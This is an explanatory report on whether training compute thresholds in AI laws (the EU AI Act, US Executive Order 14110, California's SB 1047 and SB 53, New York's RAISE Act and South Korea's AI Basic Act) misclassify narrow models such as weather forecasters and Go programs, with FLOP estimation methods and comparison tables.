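# Do training compute thresholds misclassify narrow scientific and embodied AI models?

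## What a compute threshold measures and what counts as a mistake

A training compute threshold is a rule that applies to an AI model once the number of arithmetic operations used to train it passes a fixed figure. The European Union's 2024 AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk", and requires its developer to evaluate the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

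The general compute thresholds suit large language models, which write, translate, program and answer questions on almost any subject. But a count of operations does not show what a model is for. Developers also train narrow models, which perform well on only a small set of related tasks, such as forecasting the weather, predicting the shape of a protein or playing Go. A narrow model may take an enormous amount of computation to train and be of little use outside those tasks, while another may be dangerous despite taking very little.

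### Counting the operations

A model is a large collection of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a particular structure. During training, a program repeatedly runs examples through the model, measures the error in the output and slightly adjusts the parameters to reduce it. Each pass requires a great many multiplications and additions, each of which is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. Training compute is the total number of FLOPs performed during training.

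The total number of operations is easy to confuse with a computer's speed, which is the number of operations per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of Nvidia's A100 chip, which is rated at 312 trillion operations per second and would perform about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at that rate. Reaching the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations in one week would take about 53,000 of these chips running at full speed.

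There are two common ways to estimate the total. One works from the design of the model. For a dense transformer, the standard type of language model in which every parameter takes part in processing every token (a word or piece of a word), the approximation is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 has a simple origin. When the model processes a token, each parameter accounts for one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to change the parameters, the so-called backward pass, costs about twice as much again, which brings the total to six. The paper that introduced GPT-3, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), used this reckoning and left out attention, the mechanism that relates tokens to one another, because it typically took less than 10% of the compute in the models concerned. Some newer models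 activate only part of their parameters for each token. For those, N is the active part, as in the estimates in *UberWeb* (2026).

For example, Meta reports training Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying the number of parameters by the number of tokens and then by six gives about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the figure Meta gives in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). That is nearly four times the EU threshold and well below the American one.

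The other method starts from the hardware:

C = chips × peak speed × time × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of the rated speed that chips achieve in practice, since they spend part of their time waiting for data or for one another. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the EU's Joint Research Centre with the same main title as Heim and Koessler's paper, puts the usual range for language models at 20% to 60%. Meta reported 38% to 43% on up to 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or roughly 400 trillion operations per second from each. The survey *A Comprehensive Overview of Large Language Models* (2023, since updated) lists 30.84 million chip-hours for the model. Multiplying those hours by that speed per chip gives about 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP, about 17% above the formula's result.

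The two methods usually agree less closely than that. Across 23 pairs of estimates, Erben and colleagues found that the methods differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, and they suggest that developers report both estimates and that regulators take the geometric mean. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a developer may choose either method, provided the estimate is accurate to within 30%.

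Outsiders have less information about how much compute a model used. The research group Epoch AI keeps a widely used database of AI models, and its method page, Epoch AI's *Estimation*, gives every entry an uncertainty range. The range is a factor of 3 in either direction for estimates it calls confident, 10 for likely ones and about 31 for speculative ones. The page mentions a medical model trained for a week on a single chip, where not knowing the numerical format could by itself change the estimate fourfold. This uncertainty matters little for a language model far above a threshold, but for a scientific model whose estimated compute is just below one, it can easily be larger than the remaining gap.

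The formula 6 × N × D also assumes that a model uses each parameter once per token, which is not true of many scientific and embodied models. A convolutional layer, common in image processing, slides one small set of weights across a whole image. For example, a layer with 64 filters, each covering 3 by 3 points in 64 channels, has only 36,864 weights. On a grid of 256 by 256 points, it applies them at about 65,000 positions, so a single forward pass takes around 4.8 billion operations. Counting two operations per weight would give only about 74,000. Graph networks, which some weather models use, also apply shared weights at every node and along every connection of a mesh, so the computation grows with the mesh even when the number of parameters stays fixed.

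Diffusion models, which learn to turn noise into an image or a molecular structure, have no obvious equivalent of the token count, and many also contain convolutional layers. The European Commission used the hardware method to estimate the training compute of an image diffusion model with a billion parameters. It took 200,000 chip-hours from the model's documentation, assumed a peak of 300 trillion operations per second and 50% utilisation, and calculated about 10^23 FLOP.

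The formula fails most badly in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own trials. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program trained entirely by playing against itself, searched through possible continuations before each move. Erben and colleagues estimate that this search used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP per move, while the subsequent training on the move used 10^11. An estimate that counted only the training step would miss more than 99% of the compute. An estimate based on chip-hours would include both, provided the developer recorded them.

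Even with perfect records, someone has to decide which operations to count. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the main training run, arguing that later fine-tuning usually adds around 1% and that measuring every fine-tuned version would be impractical. They acknowledge that improvements after pre-training can help as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. They also note an exception, the small robotics model Swift, whose fine-tuning used about twice as much compute as its pre-training. The European Commission counts more toward the 10^25 threshold, including fine-tuning, the generation of non-public synthetic data, and the compute behind any existing weights that a developer builds on. The total for a robot controller built on a pretrained vision-language model therefore includes that model's compute. The Commission excludes failed experiments, safety evaluations,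 and the training of a "teacher" model whose outputs help to train a smaller one.

### Why regulators count operations

A developer can know a model's training compute before the model exists, a practical advantage that few other measures share. Large training runs need budgets, reserved chips and a fixed plan. Erben and colleagues think that a developer would typically be sure, one to three weeks before the main run begins, that the run will cross a threshold. Capability tests have to wait until there is a model to test, which is too late for some precautions a regulator might want, such as protecting the weights from theft during training.

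Training compute is also easy to measure, because developers already keep the necessary figures for their own planning. The European Commission says it uses compute partly because a single figure replaces separate limits on model size and the amount of data, though it concedes that compute is "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". The cost of training rises with compute. Heim and Koessler estimate about $7 million for a run of 10^25 operations and $70 million for 10^26, using a rental price that they call optimistic. A high threshold therefore exempts most universities and small firms, at least until chips become cheaper.

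Heim and Koessler add that compute is hard to game, because a developer who uses less of it with the same methods will usually end up with a weaker model. They also argue that outsiders can check it. A cloud company knows how many chips a customer rented and for how long, and it can confirm a total without seeing the customer's data or design. However, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the regimes it examines rely on figures reported by developers and have no independent technical means of verifying them. Erben and colleagues add that checking is harder still for the EU because around 75% of data centres lie outside Europe.

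These advantages make the number easy to use, but the case that it picks out the right models is weaker. Heim and Koessler describe a chain of correlations. More compute tends to reduce a model's prediction error, lower error tends to go with greater capability, and greater capability tends to bring greater risk. Each link is imperfect. Capability can jump or stall as error falls, and risk also depends on who wants to misuse a model and how well society can defend itself. They call compute a "very crude proxy for risk".

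They conclude that a compute threshold should serve only as an initial filter. If a measure is easy to apply but crude, the duties attached to it should be light and reversible, such as notifying a regulator, evaluating the model and taking a few precautions. Expensive or permanent safeguards should depend on the results of those evaluations, and a developer whose model proves harmless should be able to drop the precautions. Other fields work in a similar way. The US Environmental Protection Agency, for example, begins an ecological risk assessment by checking whether the concentration of a contaminant exceeds a set level, and only then studies the site more closely.

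Cohere, which develops language models and so has an interest in the matter, objected in *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) that more training compute does not necessarily mean more risk. Heim and Koessler agree that some high-compute models may be of little concern and some low-compute models may be dangerous. The objection is stronger against a rule that judges a model's risk by compute alone than against one that uses compute to select models for closer review. *Beyond Training* (2026) accepts compute as a useful pre-screen but adds that such a screen does not govern what happens to a model after training.

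The filter argument has a gap that matters a great deal for narrow models. Closer examination can release a harmless model that the filter caught, but nobody examines a dangerous model that the filter let through. Heim and Koessler leave such cases partly to other kinds of regulation, and their argument is explicitly about general-purpose models. They are unsure about specialised biological tools. These generally need about one-hundredth of the compute that general-purpose models do, so a threshold low enough to catch them would cover many developers. A separate threshold for one field makes sense only if compute tracks risk within that field.

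Lowering the general threshold would not easily solve the problem either. *Small models, big threats* (2026) compared the compute needed for several harmful uses of AI with the compute used in ordinary academic and commercial work, including protein structure prediction, speech transcription and spam detection. The ranges overlapped enough that a lower limit on access to compute would disrupt many legitimate users. The study mainly concerns controls on the supply of compute rather than duties on finished models, but a regulator who lowered a single model threshold to catch small dangerous models would face the same overlap.

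### Two targets and two kinds of error

A false positive is a model that a rule catches but was not meant to cover, and a false negative is a model that the rule was meant to cover but misses. Some errors of both kinds are unavoidable because, as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) observes, most risks vary continuously, while a threshold draws a sharp boundary. The number of errors and the models involved depend on which models the rule is meant to cover, and people who argue about compute thresholds often have different targets in mind.

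One possible aim of a compute threshold is to catch models with broad, advanced capabilities (the generality target). The rationale is that a model able to do many things well will have many uses, some of them harmful and hard to foresee, and that a fault in it will spread to every product built on it. Another possible aim is to catch models that could contribute to severe harm, whether they are broad or narrow (the hazard target). The two targets overlap, since a very capable general model may also give dangerous help, but a specialised model could meet the hazard target without meeting the generality target.

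A huge weather model that lands above the threshold is a false positive whether the target is generality or hazard. It cannot write, reason or program, and a better forecast of next week's rainfall is not a plausible route to mass harm. A small protein-design model that stays below the threshold is a harder case. If the target is generality, leaving it out is correct, because the model does only one thing. If the target is hazard, the answer depends on which proteins it can design, and the amount of training compute does not settle that. Leaving it out is a false negative if the model could materially help a person make a toxin, and correct otherwise.

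The choice of target also matters for models that a rule catches. A very large biological model above the threshold would be a false positive if the target is generality, but might be correctly caught if the target is hazard. The old US order's threshold for biological sequences was a thousand times lower than its general one, which is hard to explain unless the target was hazard, since a lower threshold would be an odd way to look for broad ability. Heim and Koessler advise policymakers to decide which risks they want to counter and which models could pose them before choosing a metric. Without that decision, no one can say how often a threshold misclassifies models.

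Mistakes can also be counted as a share of the models a threshold catches or as a share of all narrow models. Erben and colleagues would use the threshold to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. If a rule caught 20 models and two were narrow scientific ones, a tenth of its catches would be mistakes under the generality target. Yet those two might be a tiny fraction of all narrow models. A regulator worried about wasted effort will look at the first proportion, while a laboratory wondering whether its next model will be caught will care more about the second.

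Finally, a model can exceed a compute threshold without its developer taking on a legal duty. The European Commission uses a lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, as part of its test for whether a model is general-purpose, and it gives the example of a weather model trained with 10^24 FLOP. Although that is ten times the threshold, the model falls outside the rules for general-purpose models because it generates no language, images or video and can competently perform only a narrow set of tasks. Compute alone would have produced a false positive, which the rest of the test prevents. How much protection a narrow model gets therefore depends on a rule's other criteria. Even a developer who is sure the rules won't apply may first have to estimate the model's compute and make the case that it is narrow.

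## What the rules say when a narrow model crosses the line

Suppose a company uses 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train a model that only forecasts the weather. The model takes in temperature, pressure, wind and humidity at points all over the globe and predicts their values some hours later. At the speed Meta reached with Llama 3.1, training it would take 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips almost a year. This training compute is twenty times the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk and twice the 10^26 FLOP threshold that American and South Korean lawmakers have used.

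A rule that covers this model misclassifies it, whether the rule is meant to target general-purpose models or hazardous ones. Seven legal texts written since 2023 differ in how they treat the model, and the result usually depends on a few words next to the compute figure.

### The European Union: breadth before compute

The EU AI Act applies its compute threshold only to general-purpose AI models. Article 3(63) defines these as models that display "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into a variety of other products. The definition excludes models that developers use only for research or prototyping before release, and it contains no compute figure. Lawmakers amended the Act in 2026, but the changes listed in Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2026) concern other matters, such as a ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual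 content and later starting dates for the rules on high-risk systems.

The recitals, the explanatory notes at the front of an EU law, make it less clear that the definition excludes weather models. Under recital 98, a model with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data "using self-supervision at scale", should count as general. Self-supervision means that the correct answers are already in the data, as when a language model learns to predict the next word of an existing text. A weather model learns in much the same way when it predicts Tuesday's recorded atmosphere from Monday's. If that recital is read literally and on its own, a large enough weather model would be a general-purpose one.

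The European Commission, which enforces this part of the Act, avoided that result in its July 2025 guidelines by adding a condition about outputs. Its indicative test treats a model as general-purpose if training took more than 10^23 FLOP and the model can generate language, including speech and computer code, or can generate images or video from text. The Commission says it singled out language because a model can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and because no other kind of output brings such a wide range of abilities. It concedes that image and video generators usually have fewer uses, but includes those that work from text because they can produce varied pictures. The wording on video also covers some world models.

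Developers use roughly 10^23 operations to train a billion-parameter model on a large amount of data, or about 17 trillion tokens by the formula from the previous section. The Commission had proposed a threshold of 10^22 when it consulted the public in April and May 2025. It raised the threshold to 10^23 because academic groups and research non-profits had trained the reference models below that level purely for research, and it did not consider those models typical of what the Act should cover. The change spares some small language models but does not affect a weather model, which the output condition excludes at either threshold.

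The test also has exceptions in both directions. The European Commission calls it "not an absolute rule" in its published answers to common questions. A model that meets the test is still outside the rules if, "exceptionally", it lacks significant generality or cannot competently perform a wide range of tasks. The rules also cover a model that fails the test but turns out to be general, so a developer cannot avoid them merely by keeping training just under 10^23 FLOP.

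The guidelines apply these principles to eight kinds of specialised model, each trained with 10^24 FLOP, and place all eight outside the rules. Two of them, the weather model from the previous section and a model that plays chess or video games, fail the indicative test because of what they produce. The European Commission treats their narrow range of tasks as confirmation that they fall outside the rules.

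The other six models meet the test for a general-purpose model and avoid that classification only through the exception for narrow models. They transcribe speech, read text aloud, increase the resolution of images, fill in damaged parts of images, compose songs from a written prompt, and generate sound effects. The transcription model, for instance, produces text and has used ten times the required compute, so the test indicates that it is general-purpose. The Commission nevertheless does not classify it that way if transcribing speech is all it can competently do. The sound-effects model may even produce some speech, but its speech is too poor to sustain a brief conversation.

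The two image examples do not fit the test very well. Models that sharpen photographs or repair damaged pictures start from an image, so they don't obviously turn text into images. The Commission still treats both as passing the test because they generate images. Developers of some scientific models, such as one that predicts the next frame of a rainfall radar, would therefore be unwise to rely on the output condition alone and should be ready to show that their model is narrow.

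The 10^25 FLOP threshold applies only to general-purpose models. Article 51 classifies such a model as having systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model has these capabilities if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can also designate a general-purpose model below that figure if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The presumption does not apply to the hypothetical weather model, even though its compute is twenty times the threshold, because it is not general-purpose.

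The developer of a general-purpose model above 10^25 FLOP can contest the presumption of systemic risk, but the European Commission puts the burden of proof on the developer. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that the model will reach it, which may be before training begins. The notice must give the compute estimate to two significant figures and explain the method used. With the notice, the developer may argue that the model's specific characteristics mean it does not present systemic risks. The Commission expects evidence such as benchmark results, or forecasts of them if training has not finished. It also strongly advises developers to describe the model's design, size, data, inputs and outputs.

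To rebut the presumption of high-impact capabilities, those arguments must "manifestly" call it into question. The Commission will consider how far the model exceeds the threshold, so the case would be harder to make for a model trained with twenty times the threshold compute. It will not accept the argument that safeguards have made a highly capable model safe, because it regards safeguards as part of managing the risk. Before rejecting a case, it must send the developer a draft of its decision and hear the developer's reply. The developer's duties continue until the Commission tells it that the arguments have succeeded. After that, the developer must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

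This procedure gives developers a useful second defence when the breadth of a scientific model is disputed. If the Commission decided that a very large model covering several physical sciences was general-purpose, the developer could still argue that the model's capabilities did not match those of the most advanced models. But the heavier duties would already apply while the developer made that argument.

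The generality requirement that excludes the weather model from the Act's systemic-risk rules also excludes dangerous narrow models. The Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models, and the Commission can designate only general-purpose models. A model that could only design toxins would therefore fall outside these rules, however dangerous it was and however much compute it had used. Under the hazard target that is a false negative, and lowering the 10^25 threshold would not correct it.

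### The United States: from "any model" to "foundation model"

American lawmakers first set compute thresholds with little or no protection for narrow models, and added a requirement of breadth later. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required breadth in one place but not in another. It defined a "dual-use foundation model" as one trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters and uses across a wide range of contexts. The model also had to perform well, or be easy to modify to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health. A weather model would not have met this definition.

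However, the order directed the Commerce Department to set technical conditions for reporting and supplied an interim trigger until it did. The trigger covered "any model" trained with more than 10^26 operations, alongside the much lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences. On a plain reading, it included a weather model above 10^26 operations, though the developer could reasonably have argued that the duty to report applied only to developers of "potential dual-use foundation models". President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department had finalized the conditions.

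California's SB 1047, which the state legislature passed in 2024, applied to a model trained with more than 10^26 operations if the computing power cost more than $100 million. In its analysis of the bill, the California State Assembly cited the cost condition in response to critics who thought the requirements onerous, and noted that only further legislation could change that condition. A cost condition protects universities and small firms, but it doesn't help a wealthy developer that trains a narrow model.

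Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, arguing that it covered both too little and too much. In his veto message, he warned that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the large ones the bill covered, or more so, and that focusing on the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that the bill would impose strict standards on even the most basic functions of a large system.

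New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, known as the RAISE Act, at first followed the same pattern. The law firm Cooley compares the act's two versions in *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The version that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 covered any AI model trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million. It also covered models made from such a model by distillation, which uses a large model's outputs to help train another. A weather company that counted as a large developer under this version would have had to pay for an independent audit every year and could not have deployed a model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm".

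By then California had already adopted a different approach. Its SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, covers only a "frontier model", and a frontier model must first be a "foundation model". The text, available in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, gives three conditions that a foundation model must meet together:

- The developer trained it on a broad data set.
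- It is "designed for generality of output".
- It is adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks.

In California, a foundation model becomes a frontier model when its training compute exceeds 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. New York's amended law, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeals the earlier article and repeats California's three conditions and compute figure almost word for word. Governor Hochul signed it in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. 김 (2026), in *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로…안전관리 의무화 확산*, reported in November that New York had already started registering the companies concerned.

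Cooley presents New York's new definition, which drops the cost condition and the distillation clause, mainly as a step towards agreement with California. For narrow models, the more important change is that the definition now covers only foundation models instead of AI models of any kind. This protects a specialised model because it is specialised, whereas the cost condition could protect it only if it happened to be cheap.

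The EU Act's definition depends mainly on what a model can competently do. The California and New York conditions depend on the training data, what the developer designed the model to produce, and what others could adapt it to do. If a company built a model for one purpose and then found that it could do many other things well, the EU definition would cover it. Under the American laws, the company could argue that it never designed the model for generality, and it is unclear from the texts whether that argument would succeed.

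Both state laws also impose more duties on larger companies. Most of the serious duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risk, apply only to developers with annual revenues above $500 million, counting affiliates. A smaller developer of a frontier model mainly has to publish basic information about it and report serious incidents. New York also exempts accredited universities in the state when they do academic research on AI models. These provisions would reduce the burden of a mistaken classification for many scientific developers, but not for a large technology company with a weather division.

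California's legislators knew that the 10^26 threshold could miss some dangerous models. The law's opening findings, in the copy kept by AGORA, state that foundation models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the bill's supporters had narrowed it to exclude foundation models below the compute threshold in response to opponents' concerns. The findings, however, mention only foundation models. The law counts expert-level help with a biological weapon as a catastrophic risk when it comes from a frontier model. A specialised biological model that gave the same help would fall outside the law, however much compute it used, unless it met all three conditions.

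### South Korea: risk instead of breadth

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026 with the same compute figure but no test of generality. Its Article 32 requires companies to identify, assess and reduce the risks of advanced AI that meets three conditions, according to *Recommendations on Draft Notice to Implement Article 32 of AI Basic Act* (2026) by BSA, a software industry group whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI. The AI's training compute must reach 10^26 FLOP, a figure that comes from the Act's enforcement decree. The AI must use the most advanced technology, and it must pose a serious, wide-scale threat to people's lives, bodily safety and basic rights.

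Two other summaries, the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* and DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*, list the same three elements, with small differences in how they describe the risk. None of the three summaries mentions a requirement that the AI be able to do many things. BSA's submission says an AI must meet all the conditions, but later treats any AI above 10^26 FLOP as covered. The first reading is more convincing, since the second would make the other two conditions irrelevant.

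Korean officials appear to read the conditions strictly. *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reports that when the Act took effect, the government believed no existing model in Korea or elsewhere met them. Jie does not report which condition officials thought was unmet, so the statement is little help in predicting how they would treat a narrow model. The immediate penalty for a mistake is small, because the government has generally suspended investigations and fines for at least a year, and a company risks a fine, capped at 30 million won (about $20,300), only if it ignores an order to correct a fault.

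The rules may change before they have much effect. The science ministry launched a working group in March 2026, and BSA expects it to consider whether cumulative compute is still a suitable criterion. Of the nine amending bills in parliament counted in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026), one would let the state designate and manage models that could seriously endanger national security or public safety. That power would target hazard directly and could in principle cover a small specialised model that falls below the current compute threshold.

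### The weather model under each text

The table shows how all seven texts would apply to the weather model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP if a large company sold it in each place.

| Text | Status in December 2026 | Does it cover the model? | What decides the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with the 2025 guidelines | In force | No | No language, and no images or video from text; a narrow set of tasks |
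| US Executive Order 14110 | Revoked in 2025 | Yes | The interim trigger's words "any model" |
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | Yes, if compute cost over $100 million | Compute and cost, with no test of breadth |
| New York RAISE Act, first version | Replaced in 2026 | Yes, if compute cost over $100 million | Compute and cost, with no test of breadth |
| California SB 53 | In force | No | "Designed for generality of output" |
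| New York RAISE Act, amended | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | No | "Designed for generality of output" |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | In force, with most enforcement suspended | Unclear | Whether a forecasting model poses a widespread risk to life, safety and rights |

The three texts that would cover the model either no longer apply or never did. For SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act, the result also depends on the price of computing. At Heim and Koessler's estimate of $70 million for 10^26 operations, training the weather model would cost about $140 million. If prices fell by 30%, the cost would drop below $100 million and neither text would cover the same model.

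Under the current California and New York wording, a lawyer could dispute two of the three conditions. Decades of global weather records form an enormous data set, but whether it is "broad" depends on whether the word refers to the amount of data or the range of subjects. Developers might also adapt the model to related tasks, such as forecasting ocean waves or air pollution, and argue about how distinctive those tasks are. The design condition is much clearer, because a model built to predict a fixed set of atmospheric measurements is not designed for generality of output. Failing that one condition is enough to exclude the model.

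South Korea is the hardest case because weather forecasts affect human life. People use them to help decide whether to evacuate before a typhoon, and airlines use them to help decide where to fly. If officials counted the consequences of a wrong forecast, a widely used weather model could meet the risk condition. If they counted only dangers that the AI itself creates, such as helping someone build a weapon, the model probably would not meet it. The published summaries support either interpretation. A risk test can exempt a harmless narrow model, as a breadth test can, but only if the regulator has decided which risks count.

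The European result would be less secure if the company trained the model to write its forecasts as short bulletins in plain language. The model would then generate text, and its compute would be two thousand times the 10^23 figure, so it would meet the indicative test. The company would have to rely on the exception for narrow models, as the developer of a transcription model does. The exception should still apply if the model could write only weather bulletins. But if the company had built on a general language model to produce the bulletins, the claim of narrowness would be much weaker, and the Commission has separate rules for companies that modify someone else's model.

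### How much generality is significant?

The words that protect narrow models are also among the least precise in these laws. The EU Act does not specify how many tasks make a wide range, how well a model must perform them, or how to tell one task from two. Transcribing a hundred languages could count as one task or a hundred. Forecasting storms, tracking smoke and calculating airflow over a wing could count as one task because they all involve the movement of fluids, or as three because they serve different industries. A developer can therefore make the same model sound narrow or general by describing its work in more or less detail.

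The European Commission replies that general-purpose models have such varied capabilities and uses that a precise list of required capabilities and tasks is "not feasible". That is a reasonable answer to the demand for a list, since any list would soon be out of date and a developer could stay outside the rules by leaving out one item. The Commission also points out that many companies and researchers have to decide whether the rules apply to them, so the conditions should be simple to check. Compute and type of output are fairly simple to check. The Commission is looking for other measures that small developers could easily use, and may take benchmark results into account in future.

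The reply does not help a developer whose model is near the boundary. The Commission's examples partly substitute for a list, since a developer can compare its model with them, and they suggest a generous reading of narrowness. The weather example mentions models of "physical systems", which could mean that a model covering several kinds of physical system still counts as narrow, or only that a model of any one such system does. The guidelines do not bind the courts, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. Since August 2026 the Commission has also had the power to fine non-compliant developers of general-purpose models, so a developer that wrongly treats its model as narrow could be fined. A cautious company might therefore accept duties it does not owe, which would be a false positive that no regulator had decided on.

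The American laws have the same weakness and give less guidance. They do not define "broad", "generality" or "distinctive", and they include no worked examples. New York's financial regulator, which will administer the RAISE Act, has wide powers to make rules and could add some. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but its required review covers "frontier model" and the two classes of developer, not "foundation model". The department must also favour definitions that are simple to apply and that outsiders can verify, which suits a compute figure much better than a judgement about generality.

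The vagueness of "significant generality" matters little for a model that only predicts the weather or plays chess, because any sensible reading of the term excludes both. It matters more for a model that spans several sciences, or for a robot controller that gets broad abilities from a language model. How often the laws would misclassify real models therefore depends partly on how many such borderline models exist and how much compute their developers have used.

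## Training records of game-playing and weather models

Most models that pass a compute threshold work with language. Rahman, Owen and You (2024), in *Tracking large-scale AI models*, counted 81 models in Epoch AI's database that had used more than 10^23 FLOP by April 2024. Of these, 69 were language models and 5 combined language with images. The remaining 7, about 9%, learned from audio, images or games, without text.

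That 9% is only a rough guide to how many narrow models a threshold at 10^23 would cover. Some of the 69 language models are narrow because they predict protein sequences, and a model trained only on images may still have varied uses.

The number of large models has since grown quickly. At least 324 had probably passed 10^23 FLOP by May 2025, according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). In mid-2025 Epoch AI listed 33 publicly disclosed models that it believed had used at least 10^25 FLOP, the EU's higher threshold. Thirty of them handle language, often together with images or sound. The other three, OpenAI's Sora and Google DeepMind's Veo 2 and Veo 3, generate video. Epoch AI also looked for audio, biology and game-playing models of that size and found none, though it could not confidently rule out 22 other models that it thought were below the threshold.

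These lists depend on what developers disclose. Rahman and colleagues kept a separate table of 86 models that might have passed 10^23 FLOP but whose developers had published too little to confirm it. Image, video and robotics models made up a larger share of that table than of the confirmed list, so the confirmed counts probably overstate how much language models dominate. Even among notable base models from 2023, Epoch AI had compute figures for only 44 of 70.

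Undisclosed training compute is also harder to estimate in some fields than in others. When a language model's developer doesn't disclose it, Epoch AI can estimate it from the model's benchmark scores, with an average error of a factor of 2.2. Video models have no standard benchmarks, so Epoch AI compared their output with that of Meta's Movie Gen, which took slightly less than 10^25 FLOP to train, and considered how many chips each developer had.

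A weather model with undisclosed compute would probably not appear in either table. The table of 86 includes only models with at least 3 billion parameters and 10 billion training data points. Many weather models have far fewer parameters because they apply the same weights at every point on the globe, so this filter would exclude them regardless of how much compute they used. Their absence from the tables is weak evidence that they used little compute, and their training records are better evidence.

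### Two Go programs above 10^23

The first two models in the database to pass 10^23 FLOP, DeepMind's AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, could only play Go. Both were published in 2017, and Rahman and colleagues estimate that each used more than ten times as much compute as any earlier model. No language model reached 10^23 FLOP until Google's chatbot Meena in 2020. If a government had set a threshold at that level in 2017, every model it covered over the next two years would have been a false positive, whether the threshold was meant to identify general models or hazardous ones.

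Training a Go program could use so much compute because the program made its own training data. At the earlier estimate of 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP per move for AlphaGo Zero's search, 10^23 FLOP is enough for about 1.9 billion moves, or roughly nine million games of 200 moves each. The rules determine who won, so nobody has to label anything, and the developer can keep using more compute to train a single skill for as long as the program improves.

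The classification also depends on counting the compute used for search. With the training steps alone, the same program would fall below the threshold by a factor of more than 500.

A narrow model can lead the world in training compute, as AlphaGo did, but this is rare. Rahman and colleagues found no later game-playing model above 10^23 FLOP, and by May 2025 the two Go programs made up less than 1% of models above that level.

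### From GraphCast to the newest weather models

Weather models have no equivalent of self-play, and most learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of the world's past weather by the European forecasting centre ECMWF. ERA5 covers the globe with roughly a million grid points at its full resolution of 0.25 degrees, or about 28 km at the equator.

GraphCast, from Google DeepMind, predicts the weather on that grid six hours at a time and has only 36.7 million parameters. Training it took 32 of Google's TPU v4 chips about four weeks, according to a hardware comparison in *One2N* (2026). Google rates each chip at 275 × 10^12 operations a second, and four weeks last about 2.42 million seconds. Multiplying these gives the most that the chips could have done:

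32 × 275 × 10^12 × 2.42 × 10^6 ≈ 2.1 × 10^22 FLOP

At the 20% to 60% utilisation usual for language models, GraphCast's true total would be between 4 × 10^21 and 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP.

Counting the operations directly would be more precise. *Scaling Laws of Global Weather Models* (2026) adds up the work at every node and connection of GraphCast's mesh, including each round in which neighbouring nodes exchange information. It then multiplies the total by three to cover training, and by the number of training steps. An outsider needs a model's full design to do this, whereas many papers state the chips used and the training time.

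The table below therefore uses the GraphCast calculation for every model except AERIS and BEAST, whose developers published enough for a better estimate. The parameters, hardware and times are reported figures, but every FLOP total is an estimate. Totals marked "at most" assume the hardware ran at its full rated speed, so the real totals are further below the thresholds than the table shows.

| Model | Parameters (reported) | Hardware and time (reported) | Training FLOP (estimated) | Against 10^23 | Against 10^25 | Against 10^26 |
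|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphCast | 36.7 million | 32 TPU v4, about 4 weeks | At most 2.1 × 10^22 | 4.7× below | 470× below | 4,700× below |
| Pangu-Weather (four models) | 256 million | 192 V100, about 16 days per model | At most 1.3 × 10^23 | 1.3× above | 75× below | 750× below |
| GenCast | 57 million | 32 TPU v5, 5 days | At most 6.3 × 10^21 | 16× below | 1,600× below | 16,000× below |
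| Microsoft's Aurora (pretraining) | 1.3 billion | 32 A100, about 2.5 weeks | At most 1.5 × 10^22 | 6.6× below | 660× below | 6,600× below |
| FourCastNet 3 | – | Up to 1,024 H100, 101 hours in three stages | At most 3.0 × 10^23 | 3× above | 33× below | 330× below |
| AIFS-CRPS | – | 896 H100-days | At most 7.7 × 10^22 | 1.3× below | 130× below | 1,300× below |
| ORBIT | 113 billion | 49,152 GPUs | Speed alone gives no total | – | – | – |
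| AERIS (version used for forecasts) | 1.3 billion | 3 million training images | About 2.4 × 10^22 | 4.1× below | 410× below | 4,100× below |
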